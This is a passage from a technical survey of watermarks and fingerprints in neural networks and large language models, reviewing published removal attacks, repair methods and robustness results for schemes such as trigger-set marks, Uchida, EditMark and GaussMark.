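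Lee and colleagues' count of successful attacks depends partly on their strict standard for a surviving watermark. They counted fine-tuning, pruning or copying as successful if the resulting model gave the agreed answers to fewer than 80% of the secret inputs. On CIFAR-10, the trigger-set watermark from *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* kept 60% of the agreed answers after fine-tuning and 24% after copying, so they counted it as broken in both cases. With 100 secret inputs and ten classes, chance would give about ten agreed answers, with a standard deviation of three. Even 24 is more than four standard deviations above chance, and it exceeds the threshold of about 15 that Lukas and colleagues used for the same scheme.

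Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces the number of networks defeated by ordinary fine-tuning from 36 to 19 of the 55. Neither threshold is right for every scheme, because the number of answers an unmarked network would get right by chance varies. A claim that a scheme is "vulnerable to at least five attacks" is therefore incomplete without a threshold, as is a claim of robustness. Still, results such as the fall from 99% to 4% count as defeats at either threshold.

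Some of the attacks left the watermark untouched. Lee and colleagues describe one they call evasion, in which whoever runs the stolen network looks for inputs that don't resemble ordinary pictures and answers them at random. They judged that evasion would work for 38 of the 55 networks. The scheme that resisted it best takes its secret inputs from the same kind of pictures as the training data.

Networks with more classes were harder to attack. Most attacks on networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have 100 and 200 classes, lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points, so Lee and colleagues did not count them as successes. Lukas and colleagues also found watermarks generally harder to remove from ImageNet networks, but they add that a watermark that survives on one dataset may not survive on another. Results from small, easy tasks may therefore make watermarks in larger networks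 look easier to remove than they are. Both studies tested only image classifiers.

### Schemes since 2021

Lukas and colleagues released their code as the Watermark-Robustness-Toolbox so that later developers could run the same attacks. They also recommended testing on at least one large dataset and reporting how much data an attack used. They advised checking accuracy class by class as well, because a network that stops recognizing one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes loses only about 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

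Many newer papers still test much less than this. *ComMark* reports that the network still gave 98.1% of the agreed answers to the owner's questions after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, and more than 95% after pruning of 90% of its weights. Those scores are better than those of the older schemes in the same test, but the section on removal covers only fine-tuning, pruning and quantization. The paper also tests 11 ways of altering the owner's questions before they reach the network.

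*ChainMarks* (2025) used Lukas and colleagues' categories and tested a new trigger-set mark against 16 removal attacks. On average, 67% of its agreed answers survived on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100. Four older schemes kept 58–73% on CIFAR-10 and 33–41% on CIFAR-100, so the new mark survived no better. As with StirMark's scoring, averages are a poor guide. The attacks lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.5% to 78%, so the survival figures include attacks that ruined the network and can hide one that removed the mark and left the network usable.

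*ChainMarks* argues that its watermark needs fewer agreed answers, and calculates that 14 out of 100 would keep the success rate of a random guess below one in 10 million. But an unmarked network whose answers were independent and evenly spread over ten classes would reach 14 about one time in eight. The calculation must therefore rely on networks giving very predictable answers to the noise-like secret inputs, and an owner would want to check that on many unmarked networks before using such a low threshold.

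In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution*, Tondi, Costanzo and Barni (2022) addressed what they saw as the main weakness of earlier weight watermarks, poor resistance to retraining. The model's owner uses a secret key to pick weights, gives them large values before training, and keeps them fixed while training the rest. Larger values can change more later before a watermark bit flips. Tondi and colleagues matched the distribution of the marked weights as closely as possible to that of the unmarked ones, so that the marked weights would not be conspicuous.

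They report that the mark survives pruning, quantization and transfer learning. By transfer learning they mean training the marked network for a new task, such as turning a general image classifier into one for traffic signs. This doesn't conflict with the result from Lukas and colleagues' attack of the same name. There, the attacker starts with somebody else's network, which has never contained the mark, so no mark in the original's weights could survive it. Weight shifting wouldn't obviously remove this mark, which doesn't depend on the average of the filters, but an attacker who knew the scheme would presumably try something else.

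*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) retested four newer trigger-set marks, including the entangled watermark. None of the eight existing removal methods it applied, using 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, removed all four marks. Xiao and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack. Most trigger-set schemes alter an ordinary picture and give it a new label, so the network has to learn a boundary between the original and the altered version. The attack disturbs these boundaries, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the alteration was.

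| Mark | Agreed answers before | After the best of eight existing methods | After the new attack | Unmarked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark | 99.9% | 12.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| MBW | 100% | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| MEA-Defender | 96.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Blend | 99.95% | 2.2% | 9.8% | 1.5% |

The new attack lowered accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that existing methods give a false sense of security, which is true of any one of them used alone. But for each of the four marks, at least one of the eight existing methods removed nearly all the agreed answers, and for three of the marks it did better than the new attack. A tester who ran all eight would have seen that all four marks were vulnerable. The adaptive attack added a single method that worked on every mark, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know which one a stolen network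 carries.

They also write that the attack brought every mark below the level of an unmarked network. Their figures show this only for the entangled watermark and MBW. MEA-Defender and Blend still scored several times higher than an unmarked network would, and an owner with enough secret inputs might be able to tell the difference.

Xiao and colleagues propose a replacement that avoids the vulnerable boundaries. The owner teaches the network an extra class of unrelated pictures, rather than altering ordinary ones, and later checks whether the network still groups the unrelated pictures together. On CIFAR-10, the marked network scored 97% after the new attack, against 12% for an unmarked network. When the attacker first copied the network and then attacked the copy, scores on five datasets ranged from about 65% to 89%. These results improve on the four older marks. But Xiao and colleagues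 designed the attack around how the older marks work, so the scores don't show how well the replacement would survive an attack designed against it. The high score of method C in the 2001 image benchmark had the same limitation.

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, carried out a broader adaptive retest on language models. They use "fingerprint" for both inserted marks and features a model already has. The developers of the ten schemes had mostly tested harmless changes, such as fine-tuning and new instructions to the model. Nasery and colleagues assumed that a dishonest company runs the stolen model, knows the scheme but not its secrets, and can interfere with questions and answers. In nine of the schemes, the attacks stopped 94% to 100% of the owner's secret questions from giving the expected result, with little loss in the model's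 usefulness. In the tenth, they stopped 65%, and the remaining third or so might still be enough for an owner.

Newer behavioural marks have therefore improved against the attacks that broke older ones, but have mostly done badly against attacks designed for them. The evidence on newer weight watermarks is thinner. Tondi and colleagues tested a watermark they had designed themselves, as did Yao and colleagues with NeuralMark.

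### Marks that come back

A mark that an owner can no longer read can sometimes be restored. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned networks until their trigger-set marks had weakened, then trained them further on the owner's original training data, without the secret inputs. For some types of secret input, up to 100% of the agreed answers returned, provided that fine-tuning had not moved the weights too far. Ngo and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the training problem, in which a network still close to its old solution tends to return to it and so recovers the mark.

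An owner could use this as a test, because an unmarked network should not start giving the agreed answers after training on ordinary pictures. But getting permission to train a suspect's network is difficult. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the hosting service might offer fine-tuning to its customers, or that an impartial third party could do the training. Lukas and colleagues' rule for a successful attack does not account for this kind of recovery, so some of the marks they counted as removed might have been recoverable from the modified networks, though not from copies that started with different weights. Recovery can be complete when an attack only rearranges a network. In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026), attacks that changed the structure but not the outputs left about half the bits of the Uchida mark correct, no better than chance,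 and a repair step restored every bit.

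## Changes to weights that leave the model's outputs the same

An attacker can reorder the neurons in a layer without changing the network's outputs, because the outputs depend on how the neurons connect, not on the order in which a file lists them. A layer of 64 neurons has 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹, all of which give the same outputs. Most networks also allow other changes to their weights or structure that leave the outputs the same. A weight watermark is usually written into one of these equivalent versions, and the owner's program checks for it at the positions it had in that version.

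### A network with two neurons

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights and adds the results. It passes the sum on if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network's output is

y = 2·max(0, 3x₁ − x₂) + 3·max(0, x₁ + 2x₂).

Neuron A has incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weight 2. Neuron B has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 3. For the inputs 2 and 1, A gives 5, B gives 4, and the output is 10 + 12 = 22.

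Suppose the owner reads one bit by multiplying the four incoming weights, in the order listed, by the secret key (+1, +1, −1, −1) and adding the results. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −1, and a negative sum means the bit is 0.

| Change | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output | Key's sum | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −1), (1, 2) | 2, 3 | 22 | −1 | 0 |
| Swap the neurons | (1, 2), (3, −1) | 3, 2 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
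| Double A's incoming weights and halve its outgoing one | (6, −2), (1, 2) | 1, 3 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| Add a neuron with outgoing weight 0 | (4, 1), (3, −1), (1, 2) | 0, 2, 3 | 22 | 3 | 1 |

The output stays the same for all other inputs too. Doubling works because max(0, 2z) = 2·max(0, z), and any other positive factor also works. In the last row, the key has four entries but the layer now has six incoming weights. A program that reads the first four gets a sum of 3, while one that checks the size stops with an error.

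### The same freedom in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, allow these changes in their ordinary layers and additional ones in their attention layers. *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes most of them.

An attention layer decides how much each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the others. It turns a token's vector z into a "query" zW_Q and another token's vector z′ into a "key" z′W_K, which has nothing to do with a watermark's secret key. The score for the pair is the product of the two:

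(zW_Q)(z′W_K)ᵀ = z W_Q W_Kᵀ z′ᵀ.

The attention score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix P, one can replace W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K(P⁻¹)ᵀ without changing the score, because P and P⁻¹ cancel. Similarly, for any invertible matrix C, one can replace W_V with W_V C and W_O with C⁻¹W_O, the two matrices that carry information onwards from the attended tokens.

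Many models, including Meta's LLaMA, use rotary embeddings, which mark a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in the queries and keys. This restricts the first change, because P can then only rotate and rescale each pair separately. One can still reorder the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and the entries of the vectors that pass between layers, as long as all the connected weights change to match.

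### Nine marks and a few extra neurons

*And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) attacked watermarks inside networks by transforming neurons without changing the outputs. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (2023), by the same group, added neurons instead and tested nine published watermarks that the owner reads from inside the model.

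An owner can easily spot and delete a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, so the attack adds neurons in two less obvious ways. A clique is a group of new neurons with the same incoming weights and with outgoing weights that add up to zero. In the small network, two new neurons that each have incoming weights of 4 and 1 would cancel each other out for every input if their outgoing weights were 7 and −7. A split replaces one neuron with copies whose outgoing weights add up to the original's, so B's outgoing weight of 3 might become 5 and −2. The attacker then rescales and shuffles the neurons. The attacker can do all this without training the model, having any data or knowing which watermark the model carries.

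| Mark | Where the owner reads it | Network | Performance before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | Weights | Wide ResNet | 91.55% |
| RIGA | Weights | Inception-v3 | 95.90% |
| Greedy Residuals | Weights | ResNet-18 | 55.05% |
| IPR-GAN | Weights | DCGAN, an image generator | 54.33 (FID) |
| Lottery | Pattern of weights left after pruning | ResNet-18 | 66.40% |
| DeepSigns | Activations | Wide ResNet | 89.94% |
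| IPR-IC | Activations | ResNet-50 with an LSTM, for captions | 72.06 (BLEU-1) |
| DeepIPR | Passport layer | ResNet-18 | 67.94% |
| Passport-Aware | Passport layer | ResNet-18 | 74.78% |

(FID measures the quality of generated images, BLEU-1 measures how closely captions match human ones, and the percentages are accuracy. A passport layer computes its settings from a secret input.)

Performance didn't change in any of the nine networks, but the networks grew. Adding 20% more neurons to every layer increases the number of weights between two layers by 44% (1.2² = 1.44), and the network takes more compute to run. Yan and colleagues usually needed fewer than 5% extra neurons, which means about 10% more weights.

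Eight of the nine reading programs stopped working because the layer no longer had the expected size. An owner can rewrite a program, so this is weak evidence about the marks. Yan and colleagues therefore added a step that deletes the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer fits, and then counted the wrong bits. They treated a mark as removed above a threshold that ranged from 34.5% to 46.3% wrong bits, depending on the scheme. Their message was "this is my signature", which takes 160 bits at eight bits per character. With 160 bits, the Uchida mark needed about 90 matches to count as present, only 1.6 standard deviations above chance, so the attack had to bring the message close to 50% wrong bits. It did so in most cases. DeepSigns, for example, had 47.6% wrong bits after splitting.

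Lottery is an exception. Its message is a QR code, and Yan and colleagues write that the mark survived the attack once the extra step had dealt with the layer's size. The attack therefore disabled all nine marks as published, but the simplest correction seems to restore one.

Fingerprints can have the same weakness. DeepJudge identifies copied models partly by comparing the outputs of hidden neurons. In a preliminary test, adding zero neurons or cliques pushed all four measures of this kind past DeepJudge's limits, but splitting neurons did not once the sizes were matched.

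### Which order matters to which mark

De Sousa Trias and colleagues classed reordering as a geometric attack and tested it on the Uchida mark, DeepSigns and a method that replaces scattered weights with the pixels of a small image. They used four networks: two image classifiers, one that labels the parts of street scenes, and one that compresses video. DeepSigns only suits classifiers, so there were ten combinations of mark and network.

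Reordering every layer left performance unchanged in all ten. Afterwards, between 38% and 69% of the Uchida mark's bits still matched, as did 63% and 69% of DeepSigns' bits. Some of these figures look like they come from 16-bit messages, in which 11 matches (69%) would not be unusual by chance. The Uchida mark had passed the usual tests, keeping every bit in all four networks after noise, fine-tuning and the pruning of 99% of its layer, but it failed against reordering, which those tests don't include.

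De Sousa Trias and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods is robust to reordering. The evidence for this is weaker for the pixel method. Its correlation fell from nearly 1 to between 0.11 and 0.50, but 0.50 over several hundred values would normally be far above chance.

In the retest by Lukas and colleagues, reordering removed only DeepSigns. The two studies disagree about the Uchida mark because they shuffled the weights differently. A layer's weights form a table with one row for each neuron and one column for each input. Reordering the layer's own neurons shuffles the rows, while reordering the previous layer's neurons shuffles the columns.

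Uchida's method averages over rows, so shuffling them doesn't affect the mark, but shuffling columns does because each entry of the key belongs to a particular column. DeepSigns reads the outputs of the layer's neurons in order, so it is vulnerable to shuffled rows but not to shuffled columns, which leave every neuron's output the same. The pixel method reads individual weights, so it depends on the order of both rows and columns.

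Lukas and colleagues designed their reordering attack for DeepSigns. The Uchida mark survived it because they had put the mark in the first layer, which has no earlier layer to shuffle. De Sousa Trias and colleagues later put the mark in one of the largest layers, which does have a layer before it. An owner who wanted room for a long message would probably choose a larger inner layer.

### Putting the neurons back in order

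Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, made what they believed was the first attempt at a repair. The owner generates 160 secret inputs, each of which drives every neuron in the marked layer to one of two output levels, giving each neuron a 160-digit binary code. Li, Wang and Zhu calculated that the owner can still tell 64 neurons apart when up to 65 digits of a code are wrong. To read the mark, the owner runs the secret inputs through the suspect network, recognizes each neuron by its code and puts the neurons back in their original order.

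Reordering alone cut successful verification to 0% for all four watermarks tested. With the repair, verification succeeded in 95–99% of trials on ResNet-18. The rate was 75–90% if the attacker had also fine-tuned the network, and 74–84% if the attacker had pruned neurons.

The secret inputs serve the same purpose as a template in a picture, but they stay with the owner, so an attacker can't find and remove them. The designers acknowledge that an attacker might disturb the codes by rescaling neurons, and suggest normalizing the weights first. De Sousa Trias and colleagues raised two other objections: the secret inputs contain 163,840 numbers, more than twice the 73,728 weights of the layer they protect, and a repair counted as successful with up to 40% of the message's bits wrong.

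An owner who keeps a copy of the marked model can match neurons without secret inputs. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) match each neuron to the one in the copy with the most similar incoming weights. Their measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. The method works because even neurons that behave alike can have very different weights. In one example, two neurons gave matching outputs, but the similarity of their weights was −0.02.

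They reordered the neurons in the second-to-last layer of nine networks. They could still identify every neuron in all nine after fine-tuning the networks for up to a tenth of the original training. After rounding the weights to four bits, they could identify every neuron in seven networks, although four of those seven then had error rates above 96%. The method did worst on YOLO-v5n, a small object detector. Pruning 95% of the layer's weights raised the detector's error only from 48.7% to 51.1% but made 48% of the neurons unrecognizable.

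Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of a neuron's weights. De Sousa Trias and colleagues showed that someone could make a network miss a pedestrian by changing only these sizes, which leaves every similarity at 1, so they also compare the sizes.

This is informed detection because it uses a marked copy. The owner has to reconsider the threshold, because matching every neuron to its closest counterpart in that copy also makes an unrelated network look slightly more like the marked one. More than half of the unrelated network's bits may then match by chance, so the false-alarm calculation that treats each bit as a fair coin toss no longer holds. The owner can correct for this by realigning a set of unmarked networks in the same way and setting the threshold from their scores.

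### Removing the extra neurons

An owner also has to deal with added neurons. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* presents a program for this, CANON. It runs sample inputs through the suspect network and looks for groups of neurons whose outputs are always proportional to one another. If a group has no combined effect on any later layer, CANON deletes it. Otherwise, it merges the group into one neuron and adjusts every layer that receives the output.

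In its designers' tests, CANON restored all marks from the same nine schemes to their original scores in four kinds of image network with 20% extra neurons. It usually took about ten seconds, and it made no structural changes to marked networks that nobody had attacked.

However, the perfect scores depend on having a clean copy of the marked model. Without one, eight of the nine schemes had only 33–61% of their bits right after the repair. Only RIGA recovered, with 90–99%. Yan and colleagues had seen the same problem earlier. When they merged the proportional neurons themselves, the extra neurons disappeared, but the wrong bits stayed above the removal threshold for all nine marks. (That included Lottery, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that it withstood the attack.) They explain that a defender without the original doesn't know how the attacker rescaled the neurons. CANON can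 therefore restore a network's structure without the original, as its designers say, but for most schemes it can't restore the mark.

The evidence is also narrow. All the experiments used MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and CANON doesn't carry its repairs through attention layers, so it is of little use for language models yet. Its designers strengthened Yan and colleagues' attack before testing against it, but no outsider seems to have attacked CANON. One obvious attack would make the copied neurons slightly unequal, so that their outputs are no longer proportional. This would no longer leave the model's outputs exactly the same, and how much accuracy the model would lose is an open question.

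### Reading what the changes leave alone

A mark that depended only on quantities these changes preserve would need no repair. In the two-neuron network, rescaling a neuron preserves the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight. For A's first input, this product is 3 × 2 = 6 before the doubling and 6 × 1 = 6 after it. In an attention layer, the product W_Q W_Kᵀ also stays the same.

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* bases its mark on the attention product. The owner computes a set of reference numbers from the first layer's W_Q and W_K and some of the vectors in the model's embedding table, which holds a vector for every token. The owner then adjusts the vectors of 50 other tokens so that shuffling their entries in a secret order and multiplying them by the reference numbers gives almost zero. To read the mark, the owner checks whether the secret shuffles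 give smaller results than random shuffles do.

These changes don't alter the reference numbers. If an attacker reorders the entries of a token vector e with a matrix π and changes W_Q to πᵀW_Q B, the query becomes eππᵀW_Q B = eW_Q B, and B cancels against its inverse in the key. Reordering does move the entries of the 50 adjusted vectors, so the owner first has to realign them with the original embedding table by cosine similarity. The designers cite *Find the Lady* as evidence that this is reliable. The scheme is therefore partly another realignment method, and it needs the original weights.

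The designers say their mark resists reordering, rescaling and multiplication by invertible matrices. Their experiments on Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B test pruning, quantization, fine-tuning and collusion but not these three attacks, so only the algebra supports that claim.

The algebra also omits rotations of the model's internal vectors. Llama models normalize each vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't affect. Once the factors that follow this step have been merged into the next layer's weights, one can rotate all the internal vectors and adjust other weights to keep the outputs the same. A rotation mixes the vectors' entries instead of reordering them, so matching entries one by one would fail. An owner with the original table could estimate the rotation and undo it, but the published reading procedure doesn't include that step. Nobody outside the design team seems to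 have tested the mark.

Fernandez and colleagues used these changes as the watermark. Each customer receives a copy that works identically but has its own combination of reorderings, rescalings or rotations. Each place where a change is made has 256 options, so it stores one byte. The owner identifies a leaked copy by comparing it with the original. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, every byte survived fine-tuning and the pruning of half the weights.

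This mark fails against a customer who knows the method, because that customer can apply new changes as easily as the owner did. The owner would still recognize the model as an unauthorized copy but wouldn't know who had leaked it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* also concedes this, provided the attacker identifies every kind of change the owner used. The changes are nearly lossless in practice. Fernandez and colleagues measured a distortion of about 0.2% in the generated text for each kind of change and 1.8% for all of them together, presumably because computers round their results.

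### Where the likeness to bent pictures ends

Reordering a network's neurons hides the watermark without erasing it, as StirMark's distortions do in images. In both fields, owners respond by comparing the suspect image or model with an original, or by reading the watermark from properties that the change doesn't affect.

Rotating a picture by a fraction of a degree means recalculating its pixels, and viewers notice strong bending, so a limit on quality loss also limits how far an attacker can move the mark. Reordering a network doesn't reduce its accuracy, however thoroughly the attacker does it, so a rule like Lukas and colleagues' limit of five percentage points on accuracy loss doesn't exclude any reordering.

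But a change that leaves the model's outputs the same also destroys no information. An owner with a reference copy can recover a shuffled network's weights almost exactly, whereas resampling and compression permanently remove detail from a warped image. The owner can find the original order by comparing each neuron with every neuron in the copy, without searching through all the possible orders. For a layer of 512 neurons, this takes about 260,000 comparisons.

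To defeat an owner who does this, the attacker has to add changes that do affect the outputs, until the neurons no longer resemble the originals. How much the error rises before that happens varies a lot among the networks that De Sousa Trias and colleagues tested for *Find the Lady*. Noise seven times as large as the normal spread of the layer's weights raised VGG16's error from 10% to 41%, and they could still identify 99.9% of its neurons. The same noise raised the error of DeepLab-v3, which labels street scenes, only from 32% to 38%, but they could identify just 41% of its neurons.

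## Tests on the weights of large language models

Most of the networks in these tests were image classifiers, and the most reliable way to remove their watermarks was to train a copy. Lukas and colleagues copied an ImageNet network for about $10. Nobody can copy a good language model so cheaply, so a thief would normally keep the stolen weights and change them. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has no other model of the same quality, since an attacker who had one would have little reason to steal.

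People also often change language models for innocent reasons. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) surveyed the literature and the popular models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found four main kinds of change: quantization, pruning, fine-tuning and merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Besides weight watermarks and trigger-set watermarks, language models can carry text marks, which are changes to the weights that slightly alter everything the model writes. The owner can detect a text mark from the text alone. An attack that defeats one kind of mark may not affect another. For example, a company can defeat a trigger-set watermark by refusing to answer the owner's secret questions, without changing the weights.

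Of the three kinds of watermark, those read from a model's weights have the least evidence, so most of what is known about watermarks in language models concerns the other two. NeuralMark's designers tried to remove it only from image classifiers, and the invariant-based watermark has been tested only by its designers. Nasery and colleagues left watermarks read from weights to future work.

### EditMark: a message in the choice of correct answers

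*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) hides a message in how a model answers questions that have many correct answers. One question asks for five whole numbers between 100 and 190. Any five are correct, in any order, and the owner chooses which five the model gives.

In a smaller example, the model must name two of the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which allows six ordered answers. The owner lets "1, 2" stand for 00, "1, 3" for 01, "2, 1" for 10 and "2, 3" for 11, and leaves the other two unused. Naming five numbers out of 89 allows 89 × 88 × 87 × 86 × 85 ordered answers, or about 4.98 billion. That is slightly more than 2³², so one answer carries 32 bits and four answers carry 128. A secret seed determines the numbers in the questions.

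The owner edits one weight matrix W in a middle layer so that the model gives the chosen answers. The editing method, AlphaEdit, was designed to correct facts in a trained model. Each question reaches the matrix as a vector k, and the owner computes the output v that would lead to the chosen answer. The edit Δ must bring (W + Δ)k close to v. It must also give zero when multiplied by inputs that represent a large sample of the model's other knowledge, so that other answers hardly change.

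Li, Chen and colleagues repeat the edit until the answers are right. In part of each round, they add random noise to k to imitate pruning and noise attacks, an idea they took from neural image watermarks. The watermark should therefore do well against the attacks they imitate.

Embedding 128 bits took at most about a minute, and average scores on four benchmarks did not fall. The tests used five models, from GPT2-XL to LLaMA-3-8B, and measured the share of questions whose answers still gave all 32 bits correctly.

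| Change to the marked model | Questions still answered as agreed |
|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 bits | 100% in all five models |
| Light fine-tuning on 2,000 web texts, three epochs | Over 90% in four models, clearly lower in Qwen-7B |
| 50 unrelated facts edited into the marked layer | 95–100% |
| New answers to similarly worded questions edited into the marked layer | 3–40% |
| The same, with the questions worded differently | 4–74% |

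Stronger pruning also weakened the watermark, but the resulting loss in model performance varied widely. Baichuan-7B lost 27.3% on a language test, while Qwen-7B lost only 4.8% on another benchmark, close to the loss that Lukas and colleagues allowed their attackers.

The last three rows involve edits to the layer that holds the mark. The mark survived the unrelated edits, but this is weak evidence of robustness because these editing methods are meant to leave a model's other answers unchanged. Edits about similar questions removed most of the mark. Li, Chen and colleagues accept that strong adaptive attacks can remove it. They give no benchmark scores for the models after this attack, but embedding the mark by the same kind of edit had barely lowered scores.

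The informed attackers in this test knew a lot. Even those who had not seen the wording of the watermark's questions knew the layer, and they edited in answers to questions that, like the watermark's, asked for five whole-number solutions to an inequality. An attacker who knew only that the questions had many correct answers might have done worse.

The result also depends on how many correct answers the owner requires to identify a copy. GPT-J-6B still gave 26% of the agreed answers after the better-informed attack, or about one of the four per marked copy. A model choosing at random would hit a particular answer about once in five billion tries, so one correct answer could be enough. But real models do not choose at random, and many would probably list neighbouring numbers in order, so the owner would first have to check that unmarked models never give the agreed answers.

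### Ten schemes on a hostile server

Nasery and colleagues ran the broadest outside test of language-model marks, covering ten schemes. Seven are trigger-set watermarks. Two, ProFLingo and RoFL, are fingerprints in the strict sense, because they use odd questions that a model already answers in its own way. The tenth marks the text of answers on one subject.

The models were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The attacks exploited traits shared by whole families of schemes. A model trained to give a secret answer usually does so with abnormally high confidence, so the host can detect and suppress the answer. Secret questions found by automatic search tend to look like gibberish, so the host can refuse them.

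The results depend heavily on how the owner checks for the watermark. A strict owner accepts only a reply that begins with the exact secret answer. A more lenient owner may accept the answer anywhere in the reply, accept a partial match, or ask the same question in several wordings. The last column of the table gives the relative fall in the model's average score on four benchmarks.

| Scheme | Checks defeated, headline figure | With a more forgiving check | Loss of usefulness |
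|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprint | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Chain & Hash | 100% | 95% | Under 6% |
| Perinucleus | 100% | 100% | Under 5% |
| Implicit Fingerprint | 100% | 100% | Under 10% |
| FPEdit | 100% | About 90% | About 10% |
| EditMF | 94% | About 95% (Qwen), 70% (Llama) | Almost none |
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | 100% | Not applicable | Almost none |
| Subject-specific text mark | 65% | Not applicable | 8–10% |

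FPEdit and EditMF held up better than most of the others under the forgiving checks. Both methods, like EditMark, insert the answers by editing the model rather than by ordinary training. With FPEdit, this made the model's confidence less conspicuous. EditMF teaches the model invented facts, such as the name of a nonexistent novel's hero. On the Llama model, the owner could still get about 30% of these names by asking in four different wordings. Even one correct name would be hard to explain by chance, so a defeat rate of 70% may leave the owner with a good case.

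All these attacks act on the model's inputs and outputs and leave the mark in the weights. An owner who obtained the weights, perhaps through a court, could put the trigger questions to the model directly. For trigger-set watermarks, the test is therefore strong evidence that a hostile host can avoid detection, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone can remove the mark from the weights.

The tenth scheme, described in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), comes from the same group at ETH Zurich as Gloaguen and colleagues' survey. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the division changes with the preceding word. The owner trains the model to prefer green words when it writes about one subject, such as medicine, and later checks for the mark by counting them. In the designers' own tests against targeted attackers, which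 included fine-tuning on French conversations and paraphrasing the answers, the mark passed every time in three models.

Nasery and colleagues found that the preference for green words also appeared in answers on other subjects. That let them estimate which words were green after common English words and steer the model away from the green ones. Still, 35 of 100 answers passed at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, where an unmarked model would average one. An owner who pooled the answers would probably still recognize the model, if false alarms are not much more common or more clustered than the threshold implies. Nasery and colleagues also point out that an owner can ask more questions, though an attacker who noticed the questions' subject could block them. They judge this scheme more secure than those that rely on memorized answers.

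### GaussMark: noise in the weights, read from the text

*GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025) describes a text watermark that needs no training. The owner adds a small random number to every weight in part of the model, usually one matrix in one layer. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the list of these numbers, ξ, is the secret key. The marked model runs as fast as the original.

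To test a passage of text, the owner goes back to the original model. For each weight in the chosen matrix, the owner calculates how much more likely the passage would become if that weight rose slightly. This gives a second list, g. If the marked model wrote the passage, it tended to choose words that the added noise had made more likely, so g leans slightly in the direction of ξ. The score is

ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖),

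where ‖g‖ is the length of g. This is the formula that Cox and colleagues used for images in the 1990s, with ξ/σ as the secret pattern and g in place of the list recovered from the picture.

For any text written independently of the key, ψ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A threshold of 2.33 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, whether the writer was a person or another model. This guarantee is exact, which matters when a student who may have written an essay is accused of using a model. Detection has no equally general guarantee. It depends on the model and the strength of the noise, and it improves with the length of the passage.

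Block and colleagues describe GaussMark as relatively robust to edits to the text. *MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) reports that, with Llama 2 at 7 billion parameters and a 1% false alarm rate, the owner detected GaussMark in 71% of 200-token passages. Detection fell to 24% after random deletion of a fifth of the tokens, and to 44% after translation into French and back.

MarkTune starts from GaussMark's noise and trains the model further. It rewards text with a high ψ and penalizes text that strays from good human writing or from the output of a stronger model. Detection rose to 98% for untouched passages, 51% after deletions and 83% after translation. The text was about as good as GaussMark's, with a perplexity of 6.75 against 6.78. (Perplexity measures how surprising another model finds the text, and the unmarked model scored 6.55.)

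MarkTune also kept much of its signal through 1,500 steps of light fine-tuning. When Zhao and colleagues trained an unmarked model of the same design to imitate the marked model's word probabilities, the copy inherited most of the mark. This kind of copying defeats a watermark in the weights, but it passes on a text watermark because the word probabilities contain it.

### Fine-tuning and merging

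Gloaguen and colleagues independently tested GaussMark and several other text marks, including a distilled red-green mark, which trains a model to prefer "green" words on every subject. They used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and tested 100 passages of 200 tokens for each change to the model. The table gives the share of passages detected at a 5% false alarm rate, using the worst result where they tried several methods.

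| Change to the marked model | GaussMark | Distilled red-green mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 95% | 98% |
| Pruning half the weights | 91% | 98% |
| Merging, 30% original model | 82% | 82% |
| Merging, 50% original model | 68% | 50% |
| Merging, 70% original model | 33% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 500 steps | 48% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on web text, 2,500 steps | 29% | 22% |
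| Fine-tuning all weights on maths, 2,500 steps | 66% | 55% |

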